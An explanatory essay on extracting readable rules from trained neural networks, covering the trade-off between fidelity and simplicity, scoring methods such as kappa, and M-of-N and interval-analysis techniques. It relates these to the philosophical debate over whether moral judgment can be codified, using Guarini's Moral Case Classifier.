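# Extracting Explicit Rules from Trained Neural Networks and the Trade-off Between Fidelity and Simplicity

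## The dispute over moral rules and what a trained network adds

Rule extraction turns what a trained neural network does into rules that a person can read. Networks often classify cases well without showing users how they do it, and extracted rules are one way to explain it. Short rules are easy to follow but usually agree with the network on fewer cases than long ones do. There is therefore a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity, the share of test cases on which the rules and the network give the same answer. When the network classifies acts as right or wrong, this trade-off also bears on an older dispute in moral philosophy about whether anyone could state a good moral judge's knowledge as rules.

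The philosopher Marcello Guarini built a small network that brings the two subjects together. Guarini (2013) calls it the Moral Case Classifier in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*. In every case Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with a stated motive or consequence. Killing to make money is labelled "impermissible", while killing in self-defence and to defend the innocent, with many lives saved, is labelled "permissible". In a companion paper, Guarini reports using 59 cases for training and another 267 for testing. Nobody gave the network a principle such as "killing for gain is wrong", and the program's only rules were mathematical ones for computing each unit's activity and correcting errors. The trained network still sorted cases outside its training set. Either it learned to follow moral rules that nobody wrote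 down, or it sorts cases without following any.

### Networks, trees and rules

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training means repeatedly feeding in examples with known answers and adjusting the weights a little after each error.

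Guarini's network has eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. It receives each case one phrase at a time, with each phrase coded as a list of numbers. Another 24 units store a copy of the hidden units' last values, so the beginning of a sentence still affects the output at its end. The network is trained to output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. Training produces a set of weights, including 216 on the links from input to hidden units and from hidden units to output, and none of the weights can be read as a moral claim.

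This network is a classifier, a procedure that assigns each case to one of a fixed list of classes. A policy maps each situation to an action, as a chess program maps a position to a move. Both can also be written as if-then rules or decision trees, which people can read easily. An if-then rule states conditions and a conclusion, such as "If the act is a killing and the motive is money, then it is impermissible." A decision tree arranges such conditions as a series of questions. It might begin with "Was this a killing?", continue with a different question for each answer, and end every branch in a verdict. Each path from top to bottom amounts to one if-then rule, and a person can follow a small tree by hand.

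Some philosophers doubt that moral skill has much to do with rules of this kind. Churchland, in *Rules*, locates it in the trained connections of the brain and gives examples of moral competence without stated principles. Wolves and chimpanzees keep a social order without any language for expressing rules. A relative of Churchland's lost all use of language after a stroke but still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. Churchland compares the moral agent to a basketball player, who has no time to look up the relevant rule among thousands. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that people consult a list of rules before they act. Some list might still describe what people do, and rule extraction looks for such a description.

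### Uncodifiability and the holism of reasons

John McDowell defends the uncodifiability thesis, the claim that no list of rules captures mature moral competence. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell 1979) starts from the kind person, who reliably sees what a situation requires. McDowell rejects the explanation that this person deduces what to do from a general principle and a fact about the case, because it works only if principles can state the person's whole outlook. Following Aristotle, he thinks the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. However subtle a code is, he argues, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically strikes its own author as wrong, even though the author has not changed their mind.

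McDowell argues that people expect morality to fit a code because of a prejudice about consistency. Judging rationally means doing the same thing from case to case, and it seems that only a formula could settle what counts as "the same". McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil told to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fitted the rule, so none of it could show that the rule was guiding the pupil. McDowell still thinks we are right to expect 1002 from the next pupil, but he argues that our confidence rests on shared human responses, such as what strikes people as similar, and that a hidden mechanism in the pupil's mind adds nothing to it. If arithmetic also depends on those responses, then moral judgment is no less rational for depending on them openly.

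McDowell makes a similar point about teaching. Adults tell a child what to do in a few instances, with some explanation of why, and the child then copes with new ones. This is remarkable, and it remains just as remarkable if we suppose that the child has worked out an unspoken universal formula from so little instruction. These points weaken one reason for thinking that a code must exist. McDowell relies mostly on Aristotle's remark and the reader's own experience of codes that fail to support the further claim that there is no code.

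Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism (the view that moral thought does not depend on principles), argues from the holism of reasons. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, explains that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason on the opposite side. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Garrett Cullity's paper in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002) gives the particularists' leading moral example. Your enjoyment of an activity usually counts in favour of my helping you do it, but it counts against if what you would enjoy is humiliating someone.

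Holism threatens both absolute principles, such as "every lie is wrong", and contributory standards, which say only that a feature counts for or against an act and allow other features to outweigh it. Contributory standards still fix the direction in which a feature counts, and the example of enjoyment showed that this direction can change. Generalists, the philosophers who defend principles, can answer by building exceptions into the rule. A promise then gives a reason to act if the act is not immoral, if nobody extracted the promise by duress, and so on. Dancy replies that the absence of duress is not itself a reason to keep a promise; it only enables the promise to be a reason. That seems right about reasons, but it matters less to someone who wants rules that deliver the correct verdicts, since a rule can include enabling conditions. Dancy's passing point that the list of conditions has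 no obvious place to stop is a greater difficulty for the generalist.

Reversals do not by themselves rule out codifying morality. Cullity treats "some reasons change direction" and "no finite set of exceptionless principles yields the moral verdicts" as logically independent claims, and names philosophers who hold each without the other. For example, a decision tree of a few lines can codify a reversal if it checks whether an act is cruel, then counts enjoyment against the act if it is and for the act if it isn't.

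Guarini thinks the Moral Case Classifier does not need reversals. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how to learn right from wrong without principles, but Guarini interprets this network through contributory standards, which always push in the same direction but with varying force. In one of the cases offered as evidence, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so escapes nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, in line with its training, but its pattern of hidden-unit activity was closer to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones. On Guarini's interpretation, Jill's gains pushed towards permissibility and the killing outweighed them in the last step. The measurement fits this interpretation well, but it falls short of a written standard that would predict the network's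 verdict on the next case.

### Whether right acts share a pattern

The shapelessness thesis, which underlies uncodifiability, holds that no similarity statable in non-moral terms is shared by all right acts and only by them, and likewise for wrong, cruel or generous acts. The thesis does not make morality arbitrary, because two acts alike in every non-moral respect must still be alike morally. But someone who lacked the concept of cruelty might read an endless list of cruel acts, described without moral words, and never see why they were grouped together.

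In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen (2014) points out that the shapelessness thesis is about what is possible in principle, so a pattern too complex for anyone to put into words or hold in mind would still be a shape. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, only the claim that it may be true for all we know. He also suspects that many terms outside ethics are in a similar position. "Pain" and "belief", for example, may have no shape in non-psychological terms.

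The main argument against shapelessness comes from Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They observe that moral judgment responds to descriptive information. We call an act wrong when we learn that it broke a promise, right when we learn that it also saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more lives were lost as a result. People learn "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply the words to cases they have never met. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation of this ability is that the examples share a pattern which the learner has picked up, even if the pattern is very complex and the learner would state it badly.

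The pattern need not be a single common feature. Suppose one game resembles a second in being competitive, the second resembles a third in needing skill, and the third resembles a fourth in being played for fun. None of these features is common to all four games, but each game is competitive, needs skill or is played for fun. Jackson, Pettit and Smith count such an either-or property as a pattern. They add that a moral word applies to an act because of the act's other features. If those features followed no pattern among right acts, it would be incredible that people apply "right" to them so consistently.

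In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy rejected the inference that because people can learn a concept, its instances must share a pattern. Tsu gives a more detailed reply in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012), which offers several other explanations of the same ability. An enormously complex pattern would be hard to learn, and nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". Psychological experiments suggest that people learn the features of typical members instead of a feature common to all, which would explain why they are quicker to recognise a robin than a penguin as a bird. People may also reason with defaults, such as "birds fly", that give way to exceptions. What unites the instances may also lie in the people who use the word. A Chinese observer sees filial piety when an elderly man in colourful clothes dances for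 his aged parents, but an outsider may watch the performance several times, notice what the occasions have in common, and still not see why anyone would call it pious.

Tsu answers the objection that consistent use of a word requires a pattern by giving the example of "jade". The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry, and people apply it to both without trouble. "Either jadeite or nephrite" is true of every piece of jade, but Tsu thinks such a trivial pattern codifies nothing. Whether two things count as similar also depends on the measure of similarity, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not said which measure they use.

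Tsu claims only a limited defence, and the replies do show that the argument from learning is not conclusive, though some are stronger than others. The appeal to typical members doesn't require a single common feature, but it still relies on a pattern in a looser sense, because a computer could sort things by how close they lie to typical examples. The appeal to a shared way of life is the most serious reply, but the hardest to apply to machines. The Moral Case Classifier has no upbringing and no sense of what is outrageous, and anything it has picked up of our way of life came from 59 labelled cases.

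### Opaque and absent codification

A trained network has a pattern in the weakest sense, because its weights are a finite specification that fixes a verdict for every input. A list of the 326 cases with the network's answers is also a finite specification, with perfect fidelity on those cases but no verdict for a new one. McDowell did not deny that specifications like these exist, and they are not what Jackson, Pettit and Smith hoped for. A useful definition of codification has to exclude both, so it must take length and usability into account. Here, a codification is a finite statement of rules that settles the cases and that a person could learn and apply. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, uses a similar notion, the "surveyable" standard, which has restricted length and complexity.

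On this definition, morality or a network could have a shape but no codification, because the shape might be too intricate to learn. A short rule can also fail to be a codification. "Do what a good person would do" is short, but only someone who can already recognise good people can apply it. The exceptions to the value of enjoyment raise the same difficulty. How short a rule can be depends on the words available for writing it, and Cullity suspects that the only succinct way to cover these exceptions is to speak of enjoying something "innocuously" or "permissibly".

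Under one hypothesis, opaque codification, the puzzling network follows a compact set of rules that nobody has yet extracted from it. Under another, absent codification, no compact set of rules reproduces its judgments. Both hypotheses are about the network, not morality, since a network might follow a compact set of rules and still judge badly. They also don't cover every possibility, because a short set of rules might reproduce the network's verdicts even though the network reaches them in another way, just as the pupil's first five hundred answers agreed with "add 2".

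Rule extraction seems to offer a way to choose between the two views because a network is easier to examine than a person. McDowell objected that the only evidence for hidden mechanisms is the behaviour they are supposed to explain, but he allowed that a physiological mechanism could give independent grounds for a prediction. Researchers can inspect a network's mechanism directly and test the network on thousands of new cases. If a page of rules agrees with the network on nearly all of them, that is strong evidence against absent codification for that network. If agreement collapses whenever the rules become short enough to learn, the result fits absent codification, but it would also occur if the search had missed a compact code or if the code used terms that the extracted rules were not allowed to use.

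## Deciding what the rules must match and scoring them

Claiming that short rules match a network, or fail to, requires a score for the match, and the usual score can be high even for rules that ignore most of what the network does. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules, and Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, still described them as the prevailing framework nine years later. Fidelity is the rules' agreement with the network. Accuracy is the share of test cases the rules classify correctly, whatever the network's answer was. Rules are consistent if extractions from different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way. Comprehensibility is usually measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

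### Copying the network or correcting it

Zhou defines fidelity and accuracy by formula. Let h(x) be the correct answer to a case x, N(x) the network's answer and R(x) the rules' answer, and let Pr stand for the share of test cases that meet a condition. Then:

fidelity = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Now suppose we add a case that the network gets wrong and adjust the rules to handle it. Repeating the network's answer lowers the rules' accuracy, while giving the correct answer lowers their fidelity. Zhou calls this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. An algorithm that Zhou and two colleagues published in 2003 produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one configuration, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy under another. The four criteria gave no reason to prefer either. Several other researchers had extracted rules that were more accurate than the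 network itself, and raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would reduce their accuracy to the network's.

Zhou proposes separating two goals. People who want a readable system that predicts well, and use the network only as a tool for finding one, should drop fidelity from the list. Those who want to know how the trained network works should instead drop accuracy, because rules that correct the network's mistakes misdescribe it. Both groups keep consistency and comprehensibility. The distinction is sound, although the second group should still record accuracy because it helps them check whether the rules reproduce the network's mistakes.

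Determining whether a network follows a moral code falls under the second goal. If the Moral Case Classifier classifies a killing as permissible when Guarini labelled it impermissible, rules that classify it as impermissible match his label but not the network's output. Fidelity also has the practical advantage that researchers can measure it without agreeing on which acts are right, so they can use unlabelled cases.

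### What fidelity implies about accuracy

Where the rules and the network give the same answer, either both are right or both are wrong, so these cases add equally to the two accuracies. Any difference must come from the cases on which they disagree, whose share is 1 − fidelity. Therefore:

|accuracy of rules − accuracy of network| ≤ 1 − fidelity

When there are only two possible answers, either the network or the extracted rules must be right whenever they disagree, so we can calculate how often each is right alone from their accuracies and the rules' fidelity. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, report these figures for TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a network. On a heart-disease data set of 303 patients, the network was right in 84.5% of cases and the tree in 81.8%, a difference of 2.7 points. The tree's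 fidelity was 94.1%, so the two disagreed on 5.9% of cases. The network alone was right on (5.9 + 2.7)/2 = 4.3% of cases, and the tree alone on (5.9 − 2.7)/2 = 1.6%. Both were right on 84.5 − 4.3 = 80.2%, and both were wrong on the remaining 13.9%.

| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 80.2% | 4.3% |
| Network wrong | 1.6% | 13.9% |

The tree misdiagnosed about 13 patients whom the network had diagnosed correctly, and corrected about five of the network's mistakes. It repeated roughly nine-tenths of the network's errors (13.9 points out of 15.5). This is some evidence that the tree describes this particular network, though a few patients may be so unusual that any sensible model would misclassify them.

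The bound does not give the same guarantee in the other direction. Two models that are each right on 90% of cases can disagree on as many as 20% if they are never wrong on the same case.

Nor does it carry over to networks that output numbers. For these, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines a linearity score. Take the network's function f and find the linear formula g that comes closest to its outputs. The score is

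λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

where E is an average over cases and Var is the variance of the network's outputs. A score of 1 means that the linear formula reproduces the network exactly. This is an R², the standard measure of how much of the variation in one quantity a model accounts for. On a data set of medical insurance costs the linearity score was 0.92. Measured against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, a loss of 0.20 for a shortfall in fidelity of 0.08. A linear model that Eshbaugh trained directly on the costs reached 0.78.

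Eshbaugh concludes that a surrogate can explain a network's behaviour and still miss what made the network better than simpler models. This is a serious failure for someone who wants good predictions, and the directly trained model is the better choice for them. The comparison with actual costs matters much less when the goal is to describe the network.

### High scores for poor rules

Suppose a network judges 90 acts out of 100 permissible. The rule "every act is permissible" then has a fidelity of 90%, although it takes no account of what anyone did. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) applies to forensic examiners:

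kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two judges would agree by chance if each kept their own overall proportions of answers. For the constant rule it is 90%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. If a better set of rules permits 90 acts, as the network does, and agrees with the network on 96, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa is 0.78.

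*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), a comparison of many agreement statistics, warns that kappa underestimates agreement when one answer dominates. A simpler safeguard is to report fidelity separately for each answer the network gives. The constant rule scores 100% on the acts the network permits and 0% on the acts it forbids. The better rules score 98% and 80%, which shows that they miss two of the ten forbidden acts.

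High accuracy also inflates agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time and make unrelated errors will agree on 90.5% of two-choice questions. Applying kappa to whether each observer is right, instead of to their answers, corrects for this. On the heart data, unrelated errors would produce agreement on about 72% of patients. The actual agreement of 94.1% gives a kappa of 0.79, so the tree and the network agree much more than their accuracies alone would explain. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that this version of kappa is undefined when both classifiers are perfect and cannot be high when their accuracies are far apart.

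Scores still depend on which cases are in the test, however they are corrected for chance. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian housing data, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 there and in the richest tenth, but 0.289 in the poorest tenth. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) similarly describes simplified versions of neural networks that behaved like the originals on familiar data but differed from them on unfamiliar data, such as programming languages absent from training.

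This matters for moral rules because the exceptions that particularists care about may be rare in an ordinary sample. A rule that always counts enjoyment in an act's favour loses almost no fidelity if only one test case in a hundred involves enjoying someone's humiliation. On a test made up of such cases, the same rule might disagree with the network nearly every time. Researchers therefore have to look for cases where a simple rule is likely to fail.

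### Testing more than the answers

Rules can also agree with a network while relying on different features. If every lie in a test set broke a promise and every broken promise involved a lie, a rule against lying would agree perfectly with a network that responds only to broken promises. To detect the difference, we would have to change one feature while holding the other fixed and check whether the rule and the network still agree.

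In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on eleven language models, treating one model as a surrogate for another. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. Prediction fidelity was the squared correlation between two models' log-odds, which express how strongly a model favours one answer over the other. To measure attribution fidelity, the researchers deleted one sentence at a time and correlated the two models' resulting changes in log-odds. Models that agreed on the answer often depended on different parts of the text. Median prediction fidelity was 0.718, while median attribution fidelity was 0.451. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the medians were 0.719 and 0.168.

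Part of this gap comes from pooling the questions, since any two competent models will separate the yes questions from the no questions. The medians for sentences were 0.498 and 0.428 on the yes questions, and 0.407 and 0.429 on the no questions. On questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity. So prediction fidelity does not guarantee attribution fidelity, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how the questions are grouped. The experiment compared language models with each other, not with rules, but the same method would work on rules. A researcher can delete "to make money" from one of Guarini's cases and check whether the network and the rules respond alike.

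A stricter standard comes from Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. These models are pretrained networks that take in a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Biloš and colleagues accept a simple rule as a faithful surrogate only if it meets four conditions:

- its predicted probabilities correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more;
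- its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's;
- kappa between its answers and the model's is at least 0.8;
- it survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

For the model TabPFNv2, the rule was a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the network's attention to each row at layer 9. It met all four conditions on 40 of 49 data sets. For TabICLv2, the rule was to average the network's internal representations of each class and choose the class whose average is nearest. This rule met the conditions on 43. The two models are about equally accurate, but applying either rule to the other model lowered accuracy by 33 to 40 points. When Biloš and colleagues made TabPFNv2 attend equally to every row at layer 9, its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about what it would score by always choosing the most common class.

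This is much better evidence than matching answers alone, but it has limits. The cut-offs are conventional. Averaged over all 49 data sets, the vote was 5 points less accurate than TabPFNv2, which suggests large misses on some of the data sets where it failed. Biloš and colleagues present their rules as testable descriptions of the network's inputs and outputs, not as claims about its internal computation. Neither rule is a codification. "Vote among the most similar examples" is short, but the network supplies the measure of similarity, so a person could not apply it without the network.

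Interventions matter most for opaque codification. A match between the rules' verdicts and the network's can be evidence against absent codification, but showing that the network follows the rules requires evidence from inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, warns that a readable proxy may contain features that the original lacks. It recommends interchange interventions, in which researchers copy part of the network's internal activity from one case into another and check whether the output changes as the proxy predicts.

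### Measuring complexity

A fidelity score is hard to interpret without the size of the rules that achieved it. In Liu and Yang (2026), *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote surrogate formulas for 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. The formulas had a mean R² of 0.976 against the models' outputs and a median of 128 terms. A human analyst's formula with 42 terms reached 0.959, so tripling the length raised R² by less than 0.02. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician could test the longer formula but not read it at a glance.

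Which of two rule sets is simpler can depend on how size is measured. Craven and Shavlik call comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and count both the questions in a tree and the symbols in those questions. TREPAN's trees can include M-of-N questions. For example, a question that tests whether at least two of three listed conditions hold counts as one question but three symbols. On the heart data, TREPAN's trees averaged 11.8 questions, against 17.5 for trees from C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns directly from the data. But TREPAN's trees had more symbols, averaging 20.8 against 17.5.

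*A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* describes another measure, prediction-explanation size, which the computer scientist Alex Freitas proposed. It depends mainly on the average number of conditions per rule, so it reflects how much someone must read to understand a single prediction, but like the other counts, it is incomplete.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
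| Number of rules | How long each rule is, and whether rules overlap |
| Conditions per rule | How many rules a reader must search through |
| Questions in a tree | How hard each question is to answer |
| Symbols | The effort of combining conditions, as in "at least two of three" |
| Prediction-explanation size | Whether a reader can grasp the rules as a whole |

None of them takes account of vocabulary either: a condition containing Cullity's word "innocuously" counts the same as one that anybody could check.

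These counts are popular, but evidence about how readers respond to rules is limited. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) says a list becomes daunting at about ten rules. But *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) repeats Michael Pazzani's complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand. It also cites newer evidence that experts do not always prefer shorter rules. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of writing rules about loans and fraud, and readers answered 92–100% of the comprehension questions correctly for all four. Finance professionals most often preferred a "directional" rule, while AI researchers usually chose rules that add up points.

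Even predicting a system's answers correctly is an imperfect sign of understanding it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions from graphs with highlighting meant to show which part the AI had used. The highlighting was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. People predicted less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. The study tested highlighted graphs, so its thresholds may not apply to rules, but the result is a good reason to ask readers both to apply a set of rules and to explain it.

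### What to report with a score

A reader can interpret a fidelity score if the researchers also report:

- whether they want to describe the network or to predict well;
- the network's accuracy, the rules' accuracy and the fidelity, all on the same unseen cases;
- the fidelity for each answer the network gives, the score of the best constant rule, and kappa;
- how they chose the test cases, with separate scores for rare and unfamiliar kinds;
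- the number of cases and a margin of error (for 94.1% on 303 patients, sampling alone gives a range of about 91% to 97%);
- the size of the rules in at least two units, and the vocabulary they use;
- whether repeated extractions give the same classifications;
- at least one test that changes the inputs or the network's internal activity;
- the level of fidelity they count as sufficient, and why. *Petal-X* (2024), for example, judged a simplified model of heart risk by comparing its fidelity with that of the existing score charts for the same risk model.

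## Reading rules from a network's weights and units

The oldest way to extract rules from a neural network is to look inside it and work out what activates each unit. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) call this approach decompositional in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*. It produces a rule for every hidden and output unit, then combines these into rules that map the network's inputs to its outputs.

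The first extraction method has been dated to 1988, when Stephen Gallant published an article on connectionist expert systems. Expert systems were advice-giving programs that usually relied on hand-written rules. Gallant's version contained no rules and stored its knowledge as a matrix of whole numbers, the weights of a network. It could still justify a conclusion with an if-then rule by listing enough known facts to determine a unit's output regardless of the other inputs.

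### From one unit to a set of rules

A threshold unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose a unit has three inputs, each 0 or 1, which indicate whether an act broke a promise, injured someone and was done for money. Each weight is 2 and the threshold is 3. One true condition gives a sum of 2 and two give 4, so the unit switches on exactly when at least two conditions hold. This is an M-of-N rule with M = 2 and N = 3. Expressing it with only "and" takes three rules, one for each pair of conditions.

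Negative weights fit the same pattern. If we add a fourth input for the victim's consent, with a weight of −2, all three other conditions must hold when the victim consented, but two are enough when the victim did not. This is equivalent to requiring at least three of four conditions, the fourth being "no consent".

The Subset method searches systematically for combinations of inputs that are enough to push a unit past its threshold. As Towell and Shavlik (1993) describe it in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, the program tests single inputs, then pairs, triples and so on, writes each sufficient combination as a rule and deletes the redundant ones. The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, from 1,024 for ten inputs to more than a million for twenty. Saito and Nakano, who used a version of this search in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per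 rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units.

Some units need a long list of "and" rules, however fast the computer that extracts them. Consider a unit with ten inputs, each with a weight of 2, and a threshold of 9. It turns on when at least five inputs are on. An "and" rule that covers a case with exactly five inputs on must name all five, because a rule that left one out would also fire when only the other four were on. Each rule can therefore cover only one such case. There are 252 ways to choose five inputs from ten, so the unit needs 252 rules with 1,260 conditions in total. The single rule "at least five of these ten inputs are on" is equivalent to the whole list.

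Combining the rules of different units multiplies their number again. Suppose an output unit needs two of three hidden units to be on, and each hidden unit needs two of its own three inputs. Expressing this in terms of the inputs takes 27 "and" rules with four conditions each. Four M-of-N rules are enough if we keep the hidden units as intermediate steps, but then a reader has to know what each hidden unit means.

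### M-of-N extraction

Towell and Shavlik deal with the problem of meaning by giving the hidden units names before training. They begin with an approximate set of rules from an expert or a textbook and translate it into a network. Each conclusion becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a link with a large weight. They add many weak links so that training can bring in conditions that the original rules missed. After training, their M-of-N method has six steps:

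1. Group the links into each unit that have similar weights.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that cannot affect whether the unit switches on, or that never matter for a training example.
4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weighted counts with plain M-of-N rules.

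Conditions with the same weight are interchangeable, so only the number of true ones matters. In one of Towell and Shavlik's illustrations, a unit has three links with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average weight of 1.1. If the threshold is 11, two strong links exceed it with a total of 12.2, while one strong link and all four weak ones reach only 10.5. The weak links can never change the outcome, so the rule is "at least two of the three strongly weighted conditions are true".

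The method assumes that every unit is almost fully on or off, and that training does not change the units' meanings much. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable in their networks.

They tested the method on two problems from molecular biology: recognising promoters, the short DNA sequences that start gene expression, and finding splice junctions, the borders of stretches that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. On unseen promoter examples, the extracted rules were significantly more accurate than those from Subset and C4.5, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the network's. On splice junctions, the rules did about as well as the network and C4.5, while Subset did much worse.

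The M-of-N method's rule sets were also far shorter. Subset produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, whereas one M-of-N set, extracted from a network of about 3,000 links, had nine rules. Not all nine are easy to read. One requires 3.8 times one count, plus 3.0 times a second, minus 3.0 times a third, to exceed 10, and Towell and Shavlik themselves call the rules "somewhat murky".

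The M-of-N rules had a fidelity of 99% for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for Subset. These figures are less impressive because they were measured on the training examples. When the network was wrong, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. By contrast, TREPAN's tree for the heart data repeated about nine-tenths of the network's errors. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removes weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. This helps with prediction but makes the network's mistakes harder to see in the rules.

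The DNA problems may also have favoured the method, because a promoter works if enough chemical bonds form at several possible sites, which is close to an M-of-N rule. The method needs a network that starts from rules, whereas the Moral Case Classifier started from none. Alexander and Mozer's *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* instead compares a unit's weights with templates, each corresponding to a type of symbolic expression. Even if a template matched perfectly, the hidden units would still have no names.

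### Proving a rule for the whole network

In many networks, the hidden units have no separate meanings because the information is spread across all of them. For these networks, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* proposed validity interval analysis, which tests a rule against the network as a whole. Each rule gives a range for every input and the classification that should result. To prove a rule, the program assumes that some combination of inputs within those ranges gets the opposite classification, then looks for a contradiction.

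For example, suppose the unit with three weights of 2 and a threshold of 3 can now take any inputs from 0 to 1, and the rule to check is "if the first two inputs are at least 0.9, the unit is on". If the unit were off, its total would be at most 3. But the first two inputs alone contribute at least 3.6, so the rule is true.

If the second condition is relaxed to "at least 0.5", the smallest possible total is 2.8, which produces no contradiction. The program then works backwards. For the total to stay at or below 3, the second input can be at most 0.6 and the third at most 0.1. These narrower ranges still contain possible inputs, so the rule remains unproved. It is in fact false, because inputs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 leave the unit off.

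In a network with several layers, the program passes such ranges forwards and backwards, narrowing them each time with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value that a set of linear constraints allows. If a range becomes empty, that contradiction proves the rule. Because the program treats each layer separately, it can miss a contradiction and fail to prove a true rule, but it never accepts a false one. To find rules, Thrun starts from a single case and widens the ranges as long as the proof succeeds.

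Thrun applied this to a network that had learned to calculate the position of a robot arm's tip from the arm's joint angles. The rules had to separate safe joint positions from those that would drive the arm into the table. Under one rule, the arm is safe if the second joint is at 90.5 degrees or less and the third is at 27.3 degrees or less. This rule covered 17.1% of all positions, and later rules covered much less.

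| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Each of these rules is correct about the network, yet 10,000 of them leave 15.6% of positions unclassified. The network can be described much more briefly by saying that a position is safe if the tip is no lower than the table. The list is so long because Thrun's rules could mention only ranges of individual joint angles, and the tip's height depends on several angles together. A long list of extracted rules is therefore weak evidence that a network has no short description, unless researchers have also tried rules stated in other terms.

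### Networks that read sequences

The Moral Case Classifier is a recurrent network, so its response to each phrase depends on the phrases before it. Researchers often describe such networks as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. They run the network on many sequences and record the hidden units' activity after each step. They treat similar patterns of activity as one state, note which state follows which for each possible input, and merge states if the distinction between them doesn't affect the output.

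For example, a network that detects whether a string contains an odd number of 1s might reduce to an automaton with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", that switches between them whenever a 1 arrives. The result depends on how finely researchers group the network's activity. Coarse groups merge input histories that the network treats differently, and very fine ones produce an automaton with too many states to read.

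### The cost of exact rules

Mostefa Golea proved in 1996 that finding the smallest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is computationally hard in the worst case. If a network never outputs "yes", the smallest set of rules for "yes" is empty, so a method that always found the smallest set would also show whether a network ever outputs "yes". That problem is already known to be hard.

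Checking extracted rules is also hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) considers networks of ReLU units, which output their total input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The paper shows how to turn any logical formula of a standard type into a network for which the rule "the output is always below 1" holds exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Deciding whether a rule holds is therefore co-NP-complete, both for simple ranges and for M-of-N rules. One counterexample refutes a false rule, but no method can confirm every true rule in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is an open question.

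These results concern the worst case, so some networks may be easy to read. A random sample of 1,000 cases can still estimate fidelity to within about three percentage points, but it can easily miss a rare exception, and ruling out such exceptions can be hard.

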